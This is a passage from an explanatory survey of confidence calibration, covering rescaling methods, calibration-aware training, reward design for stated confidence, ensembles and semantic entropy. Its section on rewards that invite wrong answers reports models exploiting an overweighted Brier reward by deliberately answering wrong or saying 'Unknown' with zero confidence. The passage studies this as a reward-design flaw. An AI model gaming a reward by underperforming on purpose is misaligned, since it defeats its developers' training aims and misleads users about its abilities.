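In the flight example, the third step would add case B's probabilities of 0.50 for `origin` and 0.49 for `price` to get 0.99. If the score then averages only the names and values in each query, cases B and C both get 0.99 and the wrong query gets 0.975, so all the right queries now rank above the wrong one.

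Entezari Maleki and colleagues tested the score on Spider and BIRD with four language models. The table compares its AUROC with that of the better way of combining all the token probabilities, which was the product on Spider and the average on BIRD.

| Test set and score | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek 6.7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, all tokens | 0.681 | 0.630 | 0.772 | 0.705 |
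| Spider, SQL-aware | 0.717 | 0.653 | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| BIRD, all tokens | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.752 | 0.766 |
| BIRD, SQL-aware | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.831 | 0.799 |

The SQL-aware score did better for every model on both sets, by 0.02 to 0.08. On BIRD it also lowered ECE from about 0.19–0.21 to 0.10–0.12. A simpler score, which used only the names of tables and columns and the values in conditions, beat the average over all tokens on BIRD. On Spider, however, its product did worse than the product of all tokens for all four models. The simpler score leaves out operators and functions, which can also be wrong. For example, a query that counts rows when it should add up prices may have every name right.

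Entezari Maleki and colleagues removed the steps one at a time for GPT-3.5 on BIRD. AUROC fell by 5.7% when they kept the trivial tokens, 3.8% when they treated upper and lower case as different, 1.2% when they ignored alternative orders, and 0.5% when they ignored synonyms. Apart from the split between upper and lower case, probability split between equivalent queries was a smaller problem in this test than trivial tokens.

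It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from token probabilities alone. The paper credits the GPT-3.5 result on BIRD (AUROC 0.791, ECE 0.12) partly to "execution grounding", which means using the results of running the query. Its main table gives the same figures for the SQL-aware score without mentioning execution grounding.

Even at the best AUROC in the table, 0.83, many errors are still mixed in with right answers, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation. No choice of tokens helps if the parser gives its mistake a high probability. If the parser in case A had given `destination` a probability of 0.995 instead of 0.90, the average over names and values would be 0.991, and the wrong query would again rank above both right ones.

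## Rescaling confidence and training for calibration

Recalibration can correct overconfident scores without retraining the model. An engineer uses a few hundred answers, marked right or wrong, to fit a map from raw scores to observed accuracy. This would not help with the wrong flight query in case A, because a map that rises with the score keeps the answers in the same order, with that query above the two right ones. Changing the order requires new information or different training, and some training methods that improve calibration make the order worse.

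### Fitting a map to marked answers

Recalibration needs examples that the network did not train on, since it gets nearly all its training examples right. Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images, recalibrated on another 5,000, and tested on 10,000 more. The engineer runs the trained network on the held-out examples, records each score and whether the answer was right, and uses these records to fit the map that rescales the scores. The network's weights stay fixed.

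Platt scaling takes one raw score $z$ per answer, such as the log-probability of an SQL query, and passes it through an S-shaped curve:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The engineer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize cross-entropy on the held-out answers. The value of $a$ sets how steeply confidence rises with the score, and $b$ shifts the curve. The fitted formula then turns any later score into a probability. A small set of answers is enough to fit two numbers, but the formula will fit poorly if the true relation between score and accuracy has a different shape.

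Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the held-out answers by score and finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose five answers, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so the method merges them and assigns each their average accuracy, 0.5. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and a new answer gets the value of the step that contains its score. The method can fit any non-decreasing shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling because a small sample can produce extreme values, such as the confidence of 1 in this example, which is based on only two answers.

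Temperature scaling suits classifiers with many labels. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit". At $T = 2$ they become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1.05, which add up to 5.42, so the probability of "cat" is 2.72/5.42, or 0.50. Other temperatures give:

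| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The engineer picks the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out examples. The two-label network described earlier gets 90% of new images right, and its chosen label always leads by a margin of 6. Cross-entropy is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so the fitted temperature is 6/2.2, or about 2.7, and confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.90.

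Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this search has exactly one solution if the held-out set contains at least one error. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as the temperature shrinks, and the method pushes confidence towards 100%. A network with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 held-out examples. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence. Mattei and Loureiro also show that the method works without the logits. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same answer, which is useful if a supplier reveals only probabilities.

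### Large gains from a single number

Temperature scaling removed most of the miscalibration that Guo and colleagues had traced to larger networks and weaker penalties on weights. They applied it and several alternatives to the same networks:

| Data and network | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet (110 layers) | 16.53% | 1.26% | 4.99% |
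| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 15.0% | 2.32% | 5.85% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet (110 layers) | 4.6% | 0.83% | 0.81% |
| ImageNet, ResNet (152 layers) | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.77% |
| 20 News | 8.02% | 4.11% | 5.52% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.65% |
| Reuters | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.15% |

On Reuters, both methods made calibration slightly worse, but there was little miscalibration to correct. More flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a whole matrix and adds a constant for each label, raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet to 25.49%. With 100 labels, it has to fit 10,100 parameters on only 5,000 images. Vector scaling, which gives each label its own multiplier, learned nearly equal multipliers, so a single temperature had already corrected most of the miscalibration.

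Isotonic regression needs an extension to handle many labels. Guo and colleagues fitted one curve per label and then rescaled the results, which can change the network's answer and lower its accuracy. For ImageNet, they had 25,000 held-out images, or about 25 for each of the 1,000 labels. Results on ImageNet vary widely between papers. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of Guo and colleagues' DenseNet from 6.28% to 5.18%, but *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) reports that it raised the ECE of a smaller DenseNet from 3.0% to 26.8%. In the same paper, Platt scaling raised the smaller network's ECE to 9.5%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.4%. A semantic parser doesn't need a separate curve for each label, because each query has a single score and is either right or wrong.

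### Why rescaling cannot find errors

Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to every confidence score preserves the order of the scores, including ties. AUROC depends only on how the scores of right answers compare with those of wrong answers, so it stays the same. The risk-coverage curve also stays the same, because a threshold of $g(\tau)$ on the new scores accepts exactly the answers that $\tau$ accepted on the old ones.

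Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever $a$ is positive, so it preserves the order of the scores. In the flight example, the wrong query A had a probability of 0.81, and the right queries B and C had 0.45 and 0.55. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, applied to the logarithms of these numbers, the scores become 0.52, 0.25 and 0.33. All three are lower, but A still has the highest. Recalibration does make thresholds meaningful. If the held-out data resemble the questions in use, an operator who sets a threshold of 90% will get answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, though there may be few of them.

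Isotonic regression can change AUROC a little because it creates ties. In the five-answer example, AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.92, but only because the method was fitted to those same answers and tied the pair that was in the wrong order. On new answers, a tie may just as easily replace a correct order and lower AUROC.

Temperature scaling is more complicated when there are three or more labels. It never changes the order of the labels for one input, so each input keeps its top answer and accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. The order of confidence between inputs, however, can change. Suppose a network gives two photographs these probabilities:

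| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Photograph 2 has higher confidence than photograph 1 before scaling and lower confidence after it. A higher temperature moves probability to the unlikely labels, and photograph 1 loses less confidence because it has only one plausible alternative label. The swap helps if only photograph 2's answer is wrong and hurts if only photograph 1's is.

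In practice, temperature scaling changes the ranking only slightly, and often for the worse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they fitted the temperature on held-out data, AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Even when they chose the temperature using the test data, AUROC rose by at most 0.24 points.

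### Training methods that blur right and wrong answers

Other methods try to prevent overconfidence during training, and these can damage the ranking more. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, an earlier paper by the same group, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested five such methods on four networks. On CIFAR-10, all 20 combinations gave a lower AUROC than ordinary training.

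The methods included label smoothing, focal loss (which gives easy examples less weight) and mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportions. The table shows their results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the group's own remedy in the last row.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers accepted when 95% of right ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
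| Ordinary | 4.14% | 0.908 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 0.869 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | lower than ordinary | 0.819 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 0.907 | 45.9% |
| Flat minima | 0.50% | 0.938 | 39.5% |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC by nine points. Selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 1.0% to 2.5%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC fell less, by 0.2 to 2.3 points for ResNet, Wide ResNet and DenseNet.

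At a threshold that keeps 95% of the right answers, however, about as many errors get through with label smoothing as without it, and perhaps slightly fewer with mixup (last column). The damage must therefore be among the more confident answers, so it matters most to someone who wants to act on only a system's most confident answers.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to how these methods affect easy examples. Ordinary training gives a clear photograph of a ship a confidence near 1 and an ambiguous one a lower confidence. Label smoothing lowers the clear photograph's confidence too, which removes information about which examples are hard. In their experiments, mixup and label smoothing lowered the ECE over all answers but raised it over the correct ones, on which the models had become underconfident. Confidence scores can have a low ECE even when they lack information about which examples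 are hard, as the constant score in the ten-answer example showed.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy improved both calibration and ranking. It steers training toward flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. It does this by averaging the weights from several points in training and by choosing each training step to lower the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. The group reasoned that an answer that holds when the weights change slightly must score well above the alternatives, and that wrong answers usually have a smaller lead. On CIFAR-100, AUROC for the same ResNet rose from 0.850 to 0.872, and ECE fell from 15.7% to 3.4%. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.847. The method requires retraining the network, so someone who only buys access to a finished model cannot use it.

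Ao and colleagues replied that rescaling can also help find errors if it treats labels differently. A classifier may be overconfident about cats and underconfident about ships, and one temperature can't correct both. Their method gives each label its own temperature, based on how overconfident or underconfident the classifier is about that label. On ImageNet, it reduced the ECE of ConvMixer, an underconfident network, from 17.4% to 0.8%, compared with 8.9% for a single temperature.

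They also gradually removed the least certain answers of a ResNet-50 and tracked the accuracy of the rest. Only their method and ordinary temperature scaling beat the uncorrected network, and theirs had the highest accuracy when they removed between 15% and 40% of the answers. The network trained with label smoothing started with the highest accuracy but fell behind after they had removed 5%. There is less evidence for label-by-label temperatures than for flat minima, since this comparison covers one network on one data set. Their result doesn't contradict the rule about increasing functions, because the correction uses the label as well as the score.

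### When the data change

A fitted map records how often answers with a given score were right on the held-out data. That accuracy may differ on other data, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution.

The map can fail when the mix of queries changes, even if the parser is as good as before on each kind of query. Suppose that among queries with a raw score of 0.9, those on a single table are right 95% of the time and those that join tables are right 55% of the time. If three-quarters of the held-out queries with this score use a single table, their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.85, so the map turns 0.9 into 0.85. A new department starts using the parser, and three-quarters of its queries with this score join tables. Their accuracy is only 0.65, but the map still returns 0.85.

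Often the accuracy for each kind of question changes as well. Somov and Tutubalina's parsers stayed miscalibrated under such shifts even after recalibration, and in 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration generally worsened under shift, whatever the method. The remedy is to mark answers from the setting where the system will be used. A rough correction doesn't need many. If 80% of answers are right, 100 marked answers give the overall accuracy to within about 8 percentage points, and 400 to within about 4. Correcting each range of scores separately takes several times as many.

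### Recalibrating SQL queries

For text-to-SQL, the simplest method is to rescale the probability of the whole query. In *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024) found that, on two test sets and with several models, this did better than follow-up prompts that ask a language model to check its query or state its confidence. It also takes less compute, since the model already calculates the probabilities while writing the query. But it has the same faults as the product of token probabilities, which ranked the wrong flight query first.

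Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, confirmed that Platt scaling is a large improvement on raw probabilities and then added new information. Their method has the parser write many queries for the same question. For each clause of the chosen query, such as the `SELECT` or the `WHERE` part, it counts how many of the other queries contain the same clause. An extended form of Platt scaling combines these frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_m$ with the overall score $z$:

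$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + a_0 z + a_1 f_1 + \dots + a_m f_m)}}$$

Suppose two queries have the same overall probability, one because the parser was uncertain about which columns to list, the other because it was uncertain about the filter. Ordinary Platt scaling must give them the same confidence. If the held-out answers show that uncertainty about the filter is more often a sign of error, the extended version gives the filter's frequency a larger weight and ranks the second query lower. Using several numbers instead of one can thus improve the ranking, and Liu and colleagues found that the extended version improved error detection as well as calibration. It still can't catch a mistake that the parser repeats in nearly every query.

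### A reward for accurate confidence

Rewarding a language model only for right answers pushes its confidence towards 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward instead of correcting the scores afterwards. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

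$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

which is correctness minus the Brier score of that one answer. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\bigr] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the last form is largest at $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the earlier case, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Answering A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, answering A with 100% confidence earns 0.20, and answering B with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

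Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which takes two paragraphs to answer. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the training data would include questions the model had little basis for answering. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

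| | Base model | Reward for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other sets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other sets: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved the average level of confidence and also the ranking, which a strictly increasing map cannot change. The model's confidence came to reflect signs of difficulty in the question and in its own reasoning. Most of the gain came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model still reached 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens.

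The average probability of the conventionally trained model's answer tokens was also a good signal. On HotpotQA, it had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's 0.69, and an ECE of 0.36, most of which Platt scaling could have removed with little effort. On the other datasets, however, its AUROC fell to 0.60 while RLCR's stayed at 0.68, so RLCR's clearest advantage is on unfamiliar questions. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on those datasets is still high, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

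### Rewards that invite wrong answers

A small change to the reward can make it favor wrong answers. Multiplying the Brier term by a weight $k$ changes the expected reward at $q = p$ to $(1-k)\,p + k\,p^2$. For $k$ up to 1, this grows with $p$. At $k = 2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever the model is less than 50% likely to be right. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns exactly 0, so on a hard question the model earns a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong.

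Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, observed this in practice. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on their own version of the altered HotpotQA questions and measured its accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
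| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, but the incentive did not always have this effect. With a weight of 2, accuracy fell to zero on the DeepMath collection of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another collection, BigMath. The formula can be used to identify which rewards are safe, but not to predict whether a model will exploit an unsafe one.

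Tan and colleagues also connect RLCR with the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Imagine a test for every target $t$ between 0 and 1, each taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence $c$ answers on the tests whose target is below $c$ and declines on the rest. Give each test a weight of $2(1-t)$ and add up the scores:

$$\text{right: } \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

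These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Other weights give other safe rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the trained models leaned toward the error that their reward penalized less. A developer can therefore choose whether a model should err toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends RLCR by also asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning. The reward for a right answer falls as the gap between the two confidences grows, and the reward for a wrong answer falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six sets of other questions. ECE was 0.50 after training for correctness only, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC. But AUROC was 0.54 with both RLCR and RL-ARC, hardly better than guessing, so the lower ECE mostly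 reflects lower confidence in general.

The Brier scores support the same conclusion. RL-ARC scored 0.26 on these sets with an accuracy of 47.3%, slightly worse than the 0.249 from giving every answer a confidence of 47.3%, though choosing that constant requires knowing the model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions. RL-ARC did better with the newer Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the unfamiliar sets and a Brier score of 0.23, better than the 0.25 from a constant score. All these models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the difference between the two Qwen models suggests that how well this training carries over to new subjects depends heavily on the model.

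## Ensembles, dropout and repeated sampling

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement therefore provides information about errors that rescaling a single score cannot. An engineer can get it by training several networks, running one network several times with random changes, or drawing several answers from a language model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models that agree may all have made the same mistake.

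### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simple recipe:

1. Choose a network design and a loss that is lowest when the probabilities are accurate, such as cross-entropy.
2. Give the network random starting weights and train it on all the training data, in random order.
3. Repeat the second step with new random numbers until there are $M$ networks. The recommended default is five.
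4. Run every network on each new input and average their probabilities. The label with the highest average is the answer, and that average is the confidence.

The networks differ because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the random starting weights affect which of these settings training reaches. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs, but nothing in the training data forces them to agree on unfamiliar ones. Training each network on its own random sample of the data made the results worse, since each sample contained only about 63% of the distinct examples.

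On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2%, an ensemble of five had 19.1% and an ensemble of ten had 18.7%. Cross-entropy fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then 0.789, so most of the improvement came from the first few networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and showed it letters. The networks generally disagreed more on letters than on digits, but of all the letters they agreed most on I, which looks like a 1.

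### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) describes Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by leaving dropout on after training and running the same input through the network several times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates how uncertain that prediction is.

Gal and Ghahramani justify this by showing that training with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which averages over many plausible settings of the weights instead of choosing one. The method works on any network already trained with dropout. In one test, they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them predict a value far outside the period covered. The ordinary network gave an absurd value with no sign that it was uncertain. With dropout left on, the value was still absurd,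 but it came with a wide margin of error.

Ensembles did better than dropout in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' tests on digits and house numbers, even with the same number of runs. Dropout also gave some of the unfamiliar letters high confidence. Its variants all come from one trained network, so they can differ less than the separately trained networks in an ensemble. The same limit appears in case A, where the parser's score for the flight query hardly changed under dropout.

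### Splitting uncertainty in two

Averaging the members' probabilities hides whether the members agreed. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities from member $m$, $\bar p$ their average, and $H$ the entropy. Then

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p) = \sum_k p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}.$$

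The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual members, and the second is the disagreement between them, which is 0 only if all members give the same probabilities.

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a photograph shows a cat and not a dog:

| | Five members | Average | Total uncertainty | Within members | Disagreement |
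|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Photograph B | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The ensemble assigns "cat" 60% confidence for both photographs. Photograph A may be so blurred that nobody could do better. For photograph B, each network is nearly certain and at least two are badly wrong, so more training examples like it would probably help. Researchers often call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

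Disagreement also determines how much averaging helps. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that an ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of the members' probabilities. If photograph B shows a cat, the members' average Brier score, summed over both labels, is 0.75, and the ensemble's is 0.32. For photograph A, both scores are 0.32.

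The split can't always distinguish a photograph that is hard to classify from one the networks haven't learned to classify. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that uncertainty shared by all the members ends up in the first term. For example, five networks that answer "cat, 60%" for every picture are perfectly calibrated on a collection where 60% of the pictures show cats. They never disagree, so all their uncertainty is in the first term, even though they use no information from the pictures.

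### Confidence on damaged images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared these methods on data that differed increasingly from the training data. For images, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The methods included an uncorrected network, temperature scaling fitted on undamaged images, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks.

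Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the damage increased. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the 80 damaged versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
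| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on mildly damaged images but much less well on severely damaged ones, because the right temperature for clean images is too low for badly blurred ones. Dropout matched the ensemble in the typical CIFAR-10 case but fell behind in the worst cases. The ensemble also had the highest accuracy on damaged images. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, did slightly better, but five networks gave most of the gain.

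The results on other data were less uniform. In a test on 37 million online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues replaced more and more of the category labels with random ones. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.366 against 0.385 for the uncorrected network, but its ECE was no better, at 0.100 against 0.097. Temperature scaling made both measures worse. Variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight, did best on handwritten digits that they rotated or shifted sideways, but they could not get it to work well on larger problems.

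Even the best method could leave many confident errors. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on the DNA of ten groups of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of those groups and 60 unfamiliar ones. Of the best method's answers with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were right.

### Can one larger network do as well?

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better only because they are larger, since an ensemble of five has five times as many weights as one member. They doubled the number of filters in a single network and found no improvement on moderately or severely damaged images.

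Abe and colleagues instead compared ensembles with single networks that did equally well on ordinary images. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had almost the same Brier score on CIFAR-10, and also on a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. The two approaches tended to help on the same pictures, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one. Across many designs, ensembles followed the same trend as single networks between results on ordinary data and results on shifted data.

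Abe and colleagues also questioned whether disagreement among ensemble members detects unfamiliar images. Disagreement was higher on shifted images, but so was the members' own uncertainty. Disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images when the members were equally uncertain about both. In this setting, it therefore added little information beyond a single network's probabilities.

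The two papers are compatible if doubling the filters did not produce a network as good as the ensemble on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues accept that a single network that good can be hard to train, and that ensembling is a reliable way to improve an existing network. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) gave their position some theoretical support in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They proved that, for a simplified kind of network, an infinite ensemble gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide network once the members are large enough to fit all their training data.

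The gain from ensembling also depends on the data and on whether the members are already calibrated. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles give the right labels roughly 20% more probability than a single network on standard image tests, but under 1% more on data made up of linked items. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles remain the usual standard for comparison, though their lead narrows if the members are calibrated first.

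Recent work on language models partly answers Abe and colleagues. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train models when text is scarce but computing power is not. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. As they made a single model larger, its loss on new text approached an estimated limit of 3.43. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models approached 3.34 as they added members, and three members were enough to get below 3.43.

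Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied the more usual case, in which text is plentiful. They measured how model size affects both the disagreement between models and the error that remains after averaging, which disagreement can't reveal. In their fitted curves for DataDecide, a family of open models, a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore reflects a growing share of the error as models get larger, and ensembles should eventually beat single models with the same total number of parameters. At the sizes they tested, however, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the single larger model.

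### Sampling answers from a language model

Asking one large language model the same question several times is a practical alternative to training an ensemble, which few organizations can afford. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this as a way to raise accuracy. The user asks the model to reason step by step, samples several lines of reasoning, and keeps the most common final answer. If seven of ten samples end in "42", the user keeps 42, and the share that agrees, 0.7, can serve as a confidence score.

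Counting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free text brings back the problem of "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning first. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Sample $K$ answers to the question.
2. Use a language-inference model, which judges whether one text implies another, to compare the answers. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other.
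3. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers in cluster $c$, and calculate

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c.$$

Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia are all worded differently. Six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is 0.90. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30, the highest value possible with ten samples. If all ten meant Canberra, semantic entropy would be 0 however varied the wording. Clustering can also go wrong. For example, "Canberra, founded in 1913" implies "Canberra" but not the reverse, so a comparison that requires implication in both directions puts them in separate clusters. *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses another version of semantic entropy, which weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

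According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that semantic entropy can detect confabulations, one kind of invented answer, and that it also works on new kinds of questions. A confabulation is an arbitrary wrong answer that tends to change from one sample to the next, as in the birthday example.

In later results, how well repeated sampling detects errors depends heavily on whether the wrong answers vary. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues that drew fifteen samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors on which the samples differed, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that all the samples repeated.

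Semantic entropy therefore looks poor on a test set with many repeated errors. On the test set in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, while BEACON, a detector that combines it with 30 other features, reached 0.825. BEACON's developers made this comparison, so it may overstate their detector's advantage.

### What the extra runs cost

All these methods multiply computing costs, but in different places. Ovadia and colleagues list the costs for the classifier methods. With ten members, passes or samples, the multiples are roughly:

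| Method | Training runs | Networks to store | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 1 | 1 | slightly more than 1 |
| Self-consistency | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The samples can run in parallel, so a user need not wait ten times as long, but the operator still pays for ten answers, including any lengthy reasoning in each. Semantic entropy also needs a language-inference model to compare the answers. Comparing every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 checks, though these usually take much less compute than generating the answers.

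Saving computation can remove the disagreement that makes the method work. Dropout in the last layer alone adds almost no computation, but on damaged CIFAR-10 images its median ECE was 0.136, worse than the uncorrected network's 0.127. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had several small language models share the first part of their training, then trained them separately. By their fitted formula, sharing the first half loses about 63% of the disagreement between fully separate models, and sharing the first 90% loses about 82%. Training only small add-ons to a shared model reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

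A more successful shortcut is distillation, which trains one model to imitate the ensemble's averaged predictions. Kim, Kotha and colleagues distilled eight models into one model the size of a single member and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. But with only one model, the operator can no longer use disagreement between members as a separate signal.

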